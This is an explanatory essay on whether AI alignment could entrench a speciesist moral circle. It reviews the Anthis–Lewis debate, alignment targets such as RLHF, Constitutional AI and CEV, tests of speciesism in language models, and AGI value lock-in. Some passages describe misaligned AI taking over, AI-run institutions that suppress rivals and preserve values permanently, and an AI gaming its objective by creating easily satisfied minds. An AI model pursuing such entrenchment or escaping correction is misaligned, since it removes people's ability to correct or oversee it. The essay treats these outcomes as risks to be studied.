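# Could aligning AI lock in a narrow moral circle?

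## What the argument claims and who made it

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence pursue the goals that someone intends for it. Writers use the term whether those goals come from the AI's designers, the preferences of people at large or a moral ideal. Much of the discussion of advanced AI concerns what happens if alignment fails, but a smaller group of researchers and advocates worries about what happens if it succeeds. People give little weight to the interests of most animals, and an AI that faithfully served people might continue to do the same. If the AI were powerful enough, people might be unable to correct the mistake later. Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern widens, published an early and detailed piece on this worry in 2018, and others have since argued for a sharper version of it.

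A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. It expands when beings that used to get less than full moral consideration get more of it. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, chose a definition of this kind because it leaves open who deserves consideration, so two people can agree that a circle has expanded even if one of them thinks the expansion was a mistake. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A digital mind is a possible mind that runs on computers and might be sentient. Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer civilization become very hard or impossible to change.

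With these terms the argument comes to four premises:

1. Alignment passes human values on to an AI, whether the values of its designers, of its users or of humanity as a whole.
2. Those values give little or no weight to the interests of most sentient beings.
3. Advanced AI may bring about value lock-in.
4. The beings outside the moral circle may be astronomically many, above all if civilization comes to contain large numbers of digital minds.

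If all of this holds, an alignment project could succeed by its own standard and still permanently exclude most sentient beings from moral concern. The argument claims that this is a risk, and the size of the risk depends on how likely the premises are to all be true. Not everyone who shares the worry defends the whole argument. Anthis, for example, wrote mostly about how narrow present values are, the chance that they become fixed, and the number of beings at stake. The claim that alignment itself passes a narrow moral circle on to machines is only a small part of his work.

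### The 2018 comparison

Anthis (2018) addressed *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Members who wanted to benefit the far future mostly worked on preventing human extinction, and AI alignment was their favoured means. Anthis tentatively ranked moral circle expansion above reducing extinction risk through alignment. He later changed the title for clarity, and it now ends with "Through Artificial Intelligence Alignment".

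Anthis used "alignment" to mean raising the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, behaves as its designers want. Alignment in this sense has no moral content of its own, so an aligned AGI would look after chickens or ignore them depending on what its designers wanted. Anthis therefore treated alignment and widening the moral circle as separate projects that compete for money and talent, and did not claim that alignment narrows the circle. In a footnote, he set aside the sense in which alignment work also favours certain values. He came closest to the stronger claim when he remarked that an analysis by Brian Tomasik, who writes about future suffering, weakly suggests that aligned AI would lead to more suffering than unaligned AI.

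Anthis argued that preventing extinction does a great deal of good only if the civilization that survives is a good one. He thought the far future had an expected value close to zero, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. He saw a significant chance that the moral circle will never reach all sentient beings, especially small or strange minds, such as a program that mines asteroids and has no face to show distress. He roughly estimated this chance at 5 to 30%, but called the estimate very intuitive and said he was not prepared to justify it. He argued that powerful beings have always used weaker ones and may go on doing so for labour, entertainment, experiments or threats. Suffering could even be useful to them if punishment turns out to motivate a sentient workforce better than reward does.

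Anthis expected the moral circle to keep widening, but the unlikely outcomes could be so bad that they lowered his average.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, had argued that even someone unsure about the future should want civilization to survive, since later generations will have more time to decide what to do. Anthis thought this reasoning assumed its own conclusion, because survival allows bad decisions as well as good ones, and keeping those options open is worthwhile only if good decisions are more likely. Others put the expected value of survival higher. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also considers the possibility that future agents might do great harm to other beings, but still supports preventing extinction.

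The post relies less on the comparison of scale than one might expect. Suppose the best possible future is worth +100, the worst −100 and an empty universe 0. Preventing extinction can then gain at most 100, while a change in values could gain up to 200. Anthis pointed out this twofold advantage and called it fairly weak, partly because the numbers depend on the definitions. For instance, an unaligned AI might create sentient workers to serve its goal rather than leave the universe empty, and preventing that would count in favour of alignment. His abstract describes the two scales as similar.

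The argument depends more on neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem already receives. Anthis knew of only one organisation in effective altruism, his own, that worked explicitly on widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while many worked on alignment. He expected this gap to last, because people have a selfish reason to want AI that does not kill them and no such reason to care about asteroid-mining software. However, the comparison changes if ordinary farmed-animal charities count as moral circle work. By his figures for 2016, Animal Charity Evaluators and the charities it recommended most highly had about $7.5 million, slightly more than the roughly $6.6 million for alignment, although alignment budgets were growing faster.

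Anthis conceded that alignment does better on tractability, meaning how far extra effort would change things. He guessed that technical research is usually easier than changing society, called this the strongest argument for alignment, and also rated alignment's track record as better. Another advantage is that an aligned AI that stays aligned needs no further work, while a society's moral progress can be reversed. He gave this little weight because he thought lock-in quite likely if AI improves very fast. He also cited lock-in in reply to people who would solve alignment first and turn to values afterwards, because by then it may be too late to change them, for example if designers fix an AGI's values at the start.

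He wrote that most of his disagreements on these questions came down to differences of intuition. He also wrote that his own view had changed after he asked himself whether speciesism (giving a being's interests less weight because of its species) and a wish to agree with his friends had drawn him to alignment.

### Lewis's reply and Anthis's answer

Gregory Lewis had donated $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on condition that Anthis publish the post, and had commented on a draft, but the post did not persuade him. In his reply, he starts from the disasters that Anthis wanted to avoid and works backwards, asking how often the moral circle of an AI's designers would have determined whether they happened.

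Lewis thought that the width of the designers' moral circle would rarely decide whether the outcome is good. A wide circle is not necessary, because speciesist designers might still give an AI a sound method for learning values, and such an AI need not repeat their moral mistakes. It is also not sufficient, because designers who care about every sentient being may still be selfish or unreflective, or hold naive views about cooperation or about how many beings there should be. Even designers without these faults could fail because of an arms race or a technical error. Lewis granted that, other things being equal, a less speciesist designer makes for a better AI. But he argued that ranking the issue alongside AI safety research as a whole would require an implausible doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", on which only people free from sin can create an AI that makes no serious moral error.

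Lewis also argued that even if the designers' moral circle matters a great deal, campaigning for farmed animals is an odd way to widen it. Work on global poverty and climate change extends moral concern too, and the campaigns that most help animals today are unlikely to be the ones that do most to prevent an AI disaster. If what AI developers think is crucial, Lewis wrote, then opening a petting zoo at DeepMind looks like a better plan than abolishing factory farming. He would have welcomed it if the Sentience Institute had turned to work far removed from ordinary animal advocacy. He still included moral circle expansion in an ideal portfolio of work on the far future, as a "fairly junior member".

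Anthis replied that these considerations made sense and that he had little to add to the post on the main comparison. He focused on the choice of campaigns. He said that farmed animals were more neglected than Lewis's alternatives and that their situation looked more like the futures he feared, because it involves vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. He was less worried about the digital equivalents of cats and dogs. He thought the serious alternatives to farmed-animal work were campaigns against speciesism in general and campaigns for digital minds. He and his colleagues had considered founding the Sentience Institute with a focus on digital sentience, but decided against that focus largely because a new nonprofit would have struggled to get traction. He expected the petting zoo, or any similar direct approach to developers, to backfire because it was too adversarial.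 He also doubted that anyone could move AI researchers very far from the views of the people around them.

This answers only part of Lewis's main objection. The objection's logical form proves little, since alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome either, and a cause can be worth working on without being necessary or sufficient. Lewis and Anthis disagree about how many possible futures would be decided by the designers' moral circle. Anthis guessed that moral circle expansion matters in somewhat more scenarios than alignment does, while Lewis thought it matters in few. Neither estimated how much advocacy could change the odds. When another commenter raised the value-learning point, Anthis doubted that even an AI designed to work out what people would want after long reflection would reliably arrive at a wide circle, because the result could still depend heavily on the values people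 hold when the reflection begins. If he is right, a good learning method would not reliably make up for speciesist designers' narrow moral circle, and Lewis's reason for thinking a wide circle unnecessary is much weaker.

### The restatement of 2021 and what came after

The version that Anthis wrote with Eze Paez for the journal *Futures* contains almost none of the comparison with alignment. Anthis and Paez argue that people who want to reduce existential risks should prioritise moral circle expansion, above all because of suffering risks (s-risks), which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. They also argue that the circle should ideally expand to include every sentient being. Their ethical argument is that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, since a choice can go well or badly for anyone who has experiences, and that people do not currently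 take all of them into account. The argument does not require that all beings matter equally, and it fits with most moral theories.

The stakes seem high because, by their figures, so many beings could be affected. About 8 billion humans share the planet with more than 100 billion domestic animals, perhaps trillions of wild birds and mammals, and perhaps more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) insects and other tiny animals. A human population spread across the supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way could reach 10<sup>38</sup>, and the same resources could support even more minds if they were simpler than ours.

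Present values leave out most of these beings, which is easier to see in people's choices than in their opinions. Anthis and Paez distinguish the circle that people report from the circle that their choices imply. Around 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of American farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6% since 1999. The reported circle seems to be growing in some societies, but the circle implied by choices has shrunk if one counts the animals on factory farms. An AI that learned from what people say might therefore acquire a different circle from one that learned from what they do.

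Anthis and Paez think groups such as women or children are unlikely to lose the standing they have won. They fear stagnation, in which the moral circle keeps widening but never includes some sentient beings. Their main example is digital minds, because these might differ so much from people that nobody would recognise their sentience.

They also offer some support for the strategy Lewis questioned, which is to campaign for beings who are excluded now in order to help those who might be excluded later. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and psychologists have found that people who see a sharp hierarchy between humans and animals tend to show more racial prejudice. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that economic growth might explain moral progress instead, though they think the evidence on the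 British slave trade favours moral causes. The evidence suggests that people who care about one group tend to care about others, but it is much weaker evidence that a campaign for hens would make anyone kinder to a computer program.

AI is a small part of the paper. Anthis and Paez mention in a footnote that expanding the moral circle faster could matter if values become fixed when an AI takes over as society's main decision-maker, and in the conclusion they urge those who will shape AGI to consider all sentient beings. They also respond to AI researcher Paul Christiano's case against trying to change long-term values, and to the danger of widening the circle too far. They describe technical AI research as another promising way to reduce s-risks, and so treat it as less of a rival to moral circle expansion than in 2018.

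It softened further when Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, listed both "some forms of AI safety" and moral circle expansion as promising ways to improve the long-term future. He scored the arguments about humanity's expansion into space and combined the scores using different methods. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. These percentages show how the totals varied with the method, not how likely good and bad futures are. He concluded that the expected value is "not highly positive" and still prioritized the quality of the future over the number of beings in it.

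Since then Anthis has changed his subject more than his view. He now describes himself as a researcher in machine learning and human-AI interaction with a special interest in digital minds. The papers on his website are mostly about how people perceive and use AI, though one from 2025 is about the risk that text from language models promotes harm to animals. Pauketat (2026) also named digital minds as the Sentience Institute's focus in *2025 End of Year Summary*, and wrote that the future well-being of all sentient beings depends on the norms people establish now. This is close to the shift that Lewis had hoped for and Anthis had thought impractical in 2018. It does not mean that Anthis thinks today's chatbots are sentient, since in 2026 he spoke of "a staggering gulf" between how brains evolved and how companies build AI, according to the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical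 on AI*.

In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, Anthis described moral circle expansion as the idea behind all of his work. He did not repeat the 2018 ranking, but he called technical attempts to constrain AI overhyped and asked for more attention to how values enter AI systems and to the whole range of outcomes between extinction and success. He still considers survival alone too low a goal, but his emphasis has moved from farmed animals to digital minds, and from whether to work on AI to which questions about AI deserve the work.

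### The stronger claim

Other writers go further and see the danger in alignment to human values itself. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* responds to the hope that an AI aligned with human values will acquire some concern for animals. It argues that human societies are deeply speciesist, so an AI that leaves out animals' interests may help to consolidate a moral framework that ignores most sentient beings. A contributor to the online debate *AI alignment to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals* argued that an AI aligned with its users' intentions will help them go on harming animals, because that is part of what they want done. The contributor added that an AI aligned with humanity's combined preferences will do no better, since even a well-chosen way of combining speciesist preferences yields a speciesist result.

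In this argument, alignment passes a narrow moral circle on to the AI, whereas for Anthis in 2018 it competed for funds. The claim is most convincing when it compares two alignment targets, because an AI aligned to speciesist preferences would probably treat animals worse than one aligned to the interests of all sentient beings. Animals would not necessarily fare better under an unaligned AI, which might have no concern for any sentient being. An aligned AI also need not copy every human prejudice. The same contributor observed that alignment work already seems to have room for keeping tribal prejudices out of AI, although many people hold them. Developers who do that are already choosing among human values, and they could in principle exclude speciesism too.

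## How alignment settles whose interests an AI counts

Anyone who aligns an AI has to decide whose interests it will take into account. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret takes up researcher Seth Baum's argument that designers cannot leave this to the AI. They must settle whose views or interests it includes (standing), how it identifies them (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). Hens cannot give an AI instructions or answer a survey, so their standing depends on which alignment target the designers choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six targets, ranging from a person's literal instructions through several kinds of preference to moral values.

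### Obedience, preferences and feedback

An AI aligned with instructions does what the user says, and an AI aligned with intentions does what the user means. In either case an animal counts only if the user cares about it. If a farm manager who doesn't care about hens' welfare asks for a cheaper way to house them, an AI that understands the request perfectly will find one without considering their welfare.

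Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a broader target, in which a machine helps people satisfy their preferences as a whole while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine safe, since one that allows for being wrong has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said the machine would learn from everything people do and have done, including every book and film.

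Under this scheme, an AI takes animals into account through people's preferences about them. According to Moret, Russell has argued that human preferences already include some concern for animals' well-being, and that an AI less short-sighted than people might act on that concern better than they do. Russell also thought it hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals directly, because it would care about them more than people do.

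Chatbot developers already use a simpler way of learning preferences. People compare answers and say which is better, and the developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that this technique is not tied to any particular system of values. Developers can use it to train a model to protect hens, but only if raters mark down answers that would harm hens. Raters may well do the opposite, because someone who asks for dinner ideas probably does not want to hear about chicken farming and will give a lower rating to a model that brings it up.

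Methods that fit an AI to what its users currently want therefore look worse for animals than methods that would give it a general respect for the interests of others. But the second kind is much harder to develop, and moving researchers towards whatever is best for animals could slow the work of making AI safe at all.

Dale and Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that human preferences are a popular target for alignment because social scientists know how to measure them and machine learning can extract them from data. They add that this does not make them the right target, and that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

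### A worked example

The following example is invented. A policy gives 100 people a benefit of 1 unit each and costs 1,000 hens 1 unit each. Each person gives a hen's unit a weight *w*, where a unit of the person's own has a weight of 1. Each person's preference for the policy is then 1 − 1,000*w*, and the sum over all 100 people is

100(1 − 1,000*w*).

An AI that maximises this sum adopts the policy if *w* is below 0.001 and rejects it if *w* is higher. An AI that counts the hens' units directly, with the same weight as people's, gets 100 − 1,000 = −900, so it rejects the policy whatever people think of hens.

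To cross this threshold, people need to care about a hen only slightly more than a thousandth as much as they care about themselves, because there are ten hens for every person and each person's concern for all of them is added to the sum separately. With enough people, the hens can even do better than they would if the AI counted them directly. If 2,000 people each gained 1 unit, the direct count would favour the policy by 1,000, but at *w* = 0.002 the summed preferences would come to −2,000. An AI with Russell's kind of target therefore won't necessarily neglect animals, but its treatment of them will depend on how much people care about them.

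The way the AI combines preferences matters too. Suppose 90 of the original 100 people don't care about hens and the other 10 have a *w* of 0.02. The sum is 90 − 190 = −100, so the AI rejects the policy, although a referendum would have passed it by 90 votes to 10.

Counting hens directly does not guarantee a good result for them either, since someone has to measure what they lose. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 post by the animal advocacy organisation Anima International, gives an estimate that a human's capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's. If each hen lost a hundred-thousandth of a person's unit, the 1,000 hens would together lose 0.01 units, and even an AI that gave them full standing would adopt the policy.

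### What people say and what they do

The value of *w* also depends on whether the AI learns it from what people say or from what they choose. Anthis and Paez distinguished these as reported and choice-based circles, and in the example they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose people's answers to a survey imply a *w* of 0.002 while their shopping implies 0.0005. An AI that learned from the survey would get −100 and reject the policy, while one that learned from the shopping would get +50 and adopt it.

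The gap between Americans' stated attitudes toward animals and how their country treats them seems to be wide. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6 on a standard speciesism questionnaire, where 1 is the least speciesist score and 7 the most. That average is slightly less speciesist than the midpoint, yet the United States keeps nearly all its farmed animals on factory farms.

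It is hard to infer what people value from their behaviour. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices. Someone who buys the cheapest eggs may not care about hens, may not know how they live, may be short of money, or may think that one box of eggs makes no difference. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices that people face. Nobody has yet had to decide how much to pay for software whose makers avoided harming a mind they knew to be sentient, so an AI would have little evidence of how people value digital minds except their stated opinions.

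One alternative is to align AI with what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would help hens if people neglect them out of ignorance. But Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed person who reasons perfectly well about means can still have any goal, including a harmful one. Gabriel concludes that no amount of data about what people do or believe can settle what an AI ought to do, since those people may be mistaken.

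### Written principles

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, partly because they can cover matters, such as animal welfare, that a focus on human wishes may miss. Developers already train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its model Claude, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles, which produces material for further training. Under this method, animals' interests count if someone includes them in the list.

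For a long time, hardly anyone working on AI ethics considered animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found that only one of 72 statements of AI ethics discussed animals, and that one came from the Serbian government. None of the 77 university courses they reviewed covered the subject. A similar survey, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, found no attention to non-humans of any kind in 76 of 84 sets of principles. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* criticises the mission statements of AI companies for the same omission, including one that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A company could quickly correct such an omission if it wanted to.

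Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, ask for a "basic level of concern" for animals, under which an AI would prevent harm to them when this requires little sacrifice. Animal Ethics proposes a similar rule and gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that takes another route if the detour is short. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, Tse, Moret and their co-authors explained that they had asked for only basic concern for pragmatic reasons, not because they thought animals were owed no more.

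A rule like this would prevent much careless harm, but it might not save the hens in the example. That depends on whether 1 unit for each of 100 people counts as a significant loss, and people who enjoy cheap eggs may say it does.

Broader principles leave even more open to interpretation. Anima International points out that many intelligent people believe deeply in compassion and fairness and still give animals almost no weight, so an AI trained to be compassionate and fair might do the same. The post's author is about 85% confident in a more explicit target, reducing the suffering and increasing the happiness of all sentient minds, whatever they are made of. The author is much less confident in anything more exact, such as a formula that ties a being's capacity for welfare to its neuron count. The author also doubts that current training could convey these differences in confidence, since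 a written constitution may not give principles the relative weights its drafters intended, and thinks some principles may turn out much more rigid than planned.

### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. It is meant to avoid locking in today's values. But as Moret points out, it still fixes whose wishes the AI extrapolates, which in the standard version are those of humans now alive. Everyone else counts only to the extent that those humans would come to care about them.

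Moret asks what people would think of a version that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Perhaps the chief executive would, after enough thought, care about everybody equally. Few people would want to rely on that, and Moret thinks animals and digital minds have even less reason to rely on humanity, given how humans treat animals now. (Whether long reflection would in fact widen people's concern is a separate question.)

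His alternative, sentientist CEV, extrapolates the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, without changing the mind itself, and work out what that mind would want if it knew more and reasoned better. It would then act on the wishes that these minds could agree on. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel would want with more knowledge and better reasoning, but he expects almost any sentient being to want very strongly not to suffer.

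Including future beings creates a technical problem. An AI that served all the beings it expected to exist after its action could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, then spend its efforts satisfying them. Moret proposes that the AI serve only the beings who exist at each moment, adding new ones as they come into existence. The beings already included would see the danger and would not want the AI to fill the world with such minds. This safeguard works only if the extrapolation makes the models as wise as Moret hopes.

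Yudkowsky has objected to directly including animals. According to Moret, he fears that minds so unlike ours might want things we would hate. He also thinks including them would be unfair to the many people who do not want animals included, because the programmers would be siding with those who care more about animals. Moret replies that everyone a decision affects has a claim to be represented in it, and that a superintelligent AI would affect all sentient beings.

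In a comment on the online version of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, a reader calls Moret's argument circular because it assumes that animals have moral worth, when someone could just as consistently assume that they have none. Moret does need this premise, but including only humans requires a premise too. His argument from Yudkowsky's own commitments is stronger. Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no say in its development. He therefore can't exclude animals because they lack power, nor can he exclude them because they lack sophisticated reasoning unless he also excludes infants.

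Moret accepts that most people would probably vote against his proposal, and he does not conclude that anyone should try to implement it. Those who prefer ordinary CEV might react so strongly that non-humans ended up worse off. Implementing the proposal almost correctly could also be terrible, for example if the AI valued digital minds enough to create huge numbers of them but failed to recognise when they were suffering. An AI with a less ambitious target would create fewer minds whose suffering it could miss.

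### What language models do now

Existing models offer some evidence about which values AI systems acquire in practice. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argued that AI systems pick up speciesism from human data, much as they pick up racism and sexism. They also noted that a speciesist model, unlike a racist or sexist one, accurately reflects what a large majority of people think and do. Developers who remove racial prejudice from a model can appeal to declarations of human rights that most countries have signed, but there is no comparable consensus about animals.

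Jotautaitė and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They used a language model to write 1,003 remarks that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for foie gras, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classified remarks about fur as wrong more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), which roughly matches public opinion in Western countries.

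The 86% is less impressive than it looks because every remark on the list was speciesist by design, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The 34% is more informative, although calling a remark about a leather jacket acceptable is not an extreme position.

In a second study the researchers gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had already used on people. On the speciesism questionnaire the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, all below the human average of 3.6. But when choosing which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always picked one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than adults or children. A third set of dilemmas involved a human and a chimpanzee who had the same illness, with only one dose of medicine between them. People favoured the human every time. The models had no preference if the two had equal mental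 capacities, and most favoured the chimpanzee if it had the greater ones. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models respond more to mental capacity than to species. Such models might still give little weight to animals with lesser capacities, perhaps including hens. The models had probably seen the questionnaires in training and may have learned which answers sound ethical.

The third study looked at what models write when nobody asks for their moral opinion. Researchers asked four models to continue a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal. If the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with it 59% of the time on average. If it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also objected to most prompts about farmed animals, so the pattern is not inevitable.

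The results resemble the gap between people's stated and practised concern for animals. The models express more sympathy for animals than the average American does, but they help with the slaughter of the animals that Americans eat. This fits the premise that AI inherits a narrow moral circle, but it does not show that alignment is the cause. The researchers did not compare the finished models with the same models before alignment training, so the attitudes may come mostly from the text the models first learned from. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both the text and alignment contribute. They found that newer and more capable models did not reliably condemn speciesism more, which they call weak evidence against the hope that better alignment with human interests will automatically help animals. They also think targeted training could reduce the bias, since the models already depart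 from average opinion in some respects.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. In spring 2026 a team led by the person who wrote the Anima International post tested newer models less formally. When asked directly, most answered that animal welfare was important. They differed more in whether they identified effects on animals that the user had not mentioned, and most in whether they defended animals' interests when doing so had a downside or the user objected. An AI that buys eggs for a company will mostly face the last two situations, because people are unlikely to ask for its views on hen welfare.

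## What could make a narrow circle permanent

Developers replace a language model after a year or two, and the next one may have a different attitude to animals. A narrow moral circle could become permanent only if something prevented this kind of correction. Brian Tomasik thought that today's values will very probably disappear in the long run, through random decay or because more competitive values crowd them out. But he also saw some chance that a single power will control civilization within the next few centuries and find a way to preserve its goals indefinitely. Values may also be able to last without a single power, since distant regions of space could each keep their own if none of them could conquer the others.

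### How an AI could keep its values

No institution has managed anything like this so far. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it feasible, and examine what an AI-run institution would need.

To make a narrow circle permanent, an institution would need a lasting record of its values. A written constitution can survive for centuries, but later readers have to guess what its drafters would have thought about cases they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, either artificial or a detailed emulation of a human brain, and ask it about each new case. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy exact for millions of years, and duplicates in many places would protect it from accidents. One goal Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution preserving is to always do what a particular group of humans would have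 wanted. If that group did not care about hens, the copies would preserve that indifference too.

The institution would also need workers who keep acting on those values. Human officials want other things as well, and they die. AI workers might have neither weakness, but only if somebody has solved alignment, which here means being able to give an AI whatever goals its makers intend. So the technical success that stops an AI from turning against its makers could also preserve their moral mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, which would make the makers' moral circle much less relevant.

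An aligned AI's values might still drift. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions that experience can change, and the values of an AI that keeps learning might be similar. The institution could guard against this by starting up an unused copy of the original AI for each important decision, or by briefing many copies in different ways and letting them vote. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy independently has a 10% chance of having drifted. A majority of a panel of three would then have drifted about 3% of the time, and a majority of a panel of eleven about 0.03%. Voting would not help if one argument changed all the copies in the same way. A cautious institution could keep its AI away from such arguments, and in the extreme case halt progress in philosophy. That would be bad for anyone outside the moral circle, because the arguments kept from the AI might include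 those for widening the circle.

Finally, the institution would need to have no serious rivals. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and watch for anyone who tried to develop weapons of mass destruction, set up a competing power or leave for unsettled parts of space. Alien civilizations could still overthrow it, and usable resources will eventually run out.

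Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that a society could store its values and hold off rivals than that it could keep those values from drifting, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Stability for millions of years on Earth would be easier, because a society that wanted only that could give up technological progress.

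The record of past governments seems to count against a permanent lock-in. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years, and the religious reforms of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to end the worship of all Egyptian gods but one, did not last long after his death. But foreign armies, the deaths of leaders and new technologies caused much of this instability, and all three might stop mattering. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems need not die, and a civilization that had already invented every important technology would face no new ones.

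Some rulers have clearly wanted such stability. Others might seek it to protect themselves, because AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that people would need far more stable institutions to live out their lives safely. Making those institutions last much longer might then take little extra effort. Lock-in also becomes more likely over longer periods. If civilization had a 0.1% chance of entering a permanent state each year, the chance would be 63% over a thousand years and above 99% over five thousand. However, lock-in could still leave room for values to change. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that would resist every source of change except ones that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

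In 2018 Anthis named two routes to lock-in besides designers fixing an AGI's values. Humanity might send out colonizing ships so fast that no later change in values could reach them. Or society might become so large and varied that reform movements could no longer spread through it. Either could happen without anyone intending it. If settlers on a distant planet treated sentient software as equipment, campaigners on Earth might be unable to do anything about it.

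The philosopher William MacAskill took up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical essay on the blog Crooked Timber, he argued that society is relatively plastic now, so people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The essay disputes these claims and objects that MacAskill and his movement have appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. The same objection would apply to anyone who wrote a moral circle into a powerful AI, however wide the circle.

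### Reversal and stagnation

The moral circle could be too narrow at lock-in because it shrank or because it stopped growing too soon. Anthis mostly fears that it will stop before it includes small or strange minds. He expects the powerful beings of the far future to care about elephants and chimpanzees, or whatever beings have a similar relationship to them by then. He is also not particularly worried that factory farms will last that long, because they produce food inefficiently.

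History gives some reason to expect the moral circle to keep growing. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and over the following century and a half most countries gave women the vote. But Magnus Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, warns against being confident that this will continue. His first example is Germany in 1900. Its Jewish citizens had been equal before the law since 1871, but by the early 1940s its government was murdering Jews by the million.

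Vinding's other examples fit stagnation better. Around 700, the Indian Buddhist Shantideva urged compassion for all sentient beings, and in the nineteenth century Lewis Gompertz in England and J. Howard Moore in the United States argued that animals matter morally. None of them persuaded his society to stop using animals, and industrial farming came later. So good arguments for a wide moral circle have existed for at least 1,300 years without prevailing. That doesn't prove they never will, since for most of that time people depended on animals for food and transport and had little leisure for moral philosophy.

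It is also unclear how much of the widening came from moral insight. Anthis points out that people in the year 500 would have disliked much of the moral change that followed, such as the West's greater tolerance of homosexuality, although they might have approved if they had known more. One commenter on his post suggested that economic growth drove most of the widening. If so, the circle would widen fastest to include those who are no longer profitable to exclude, and profitable digital workers might remain outside it for a long time.

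### Leaving values for later

Many people who work on alignment agree that today's values are flawed, and would postpone the question of values until the danger from AI has passed. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, says it would be a tragedy for any modern society to lock in its values, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs. He would first use aligned AGI to make sure nobody can destroy the world with AI. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to hand the shaping of the future to some process that allows moral growth. He says all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own values, and took concern for future minds for granted, whatever those minds are made of.

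Anthis conceded part of this in a footnote to his 2018 post. He had the impression that the AI safety community wanted to avoid locking in an AGI's values. But he thought researchers might make those values resistant to other people's advocacy, and that many people would prefer to lock them in once they realised they might dislike future values. The researchers' intentions would also have little effect if a company or government with other plans controlled the AI.

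Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, argued that trying to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. One of his reasons was optimism about moral reflection. He thought the range of human values is not very broad, and he expected people's values to converge and humanity to reach good ones in the long run. Anthis replied that Christiano had not specifically considered concern for all sentient beings, which might be less likely to emerge than values that help people cooperate. People have practical reasons to treat potential partners well, but those reasons don't apply to animals such as hens.

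*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* also quotes Christiano on how an early mistake in an AI's values could persist. He argues that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so if an AI learns a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will probably inherit the distortion. He prefers a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and tries to build successors that share the overseer's preferences even if its own are slightly wrong. Such an AI's values could still be revised, but it would widen its moral circle only if the overseer did.

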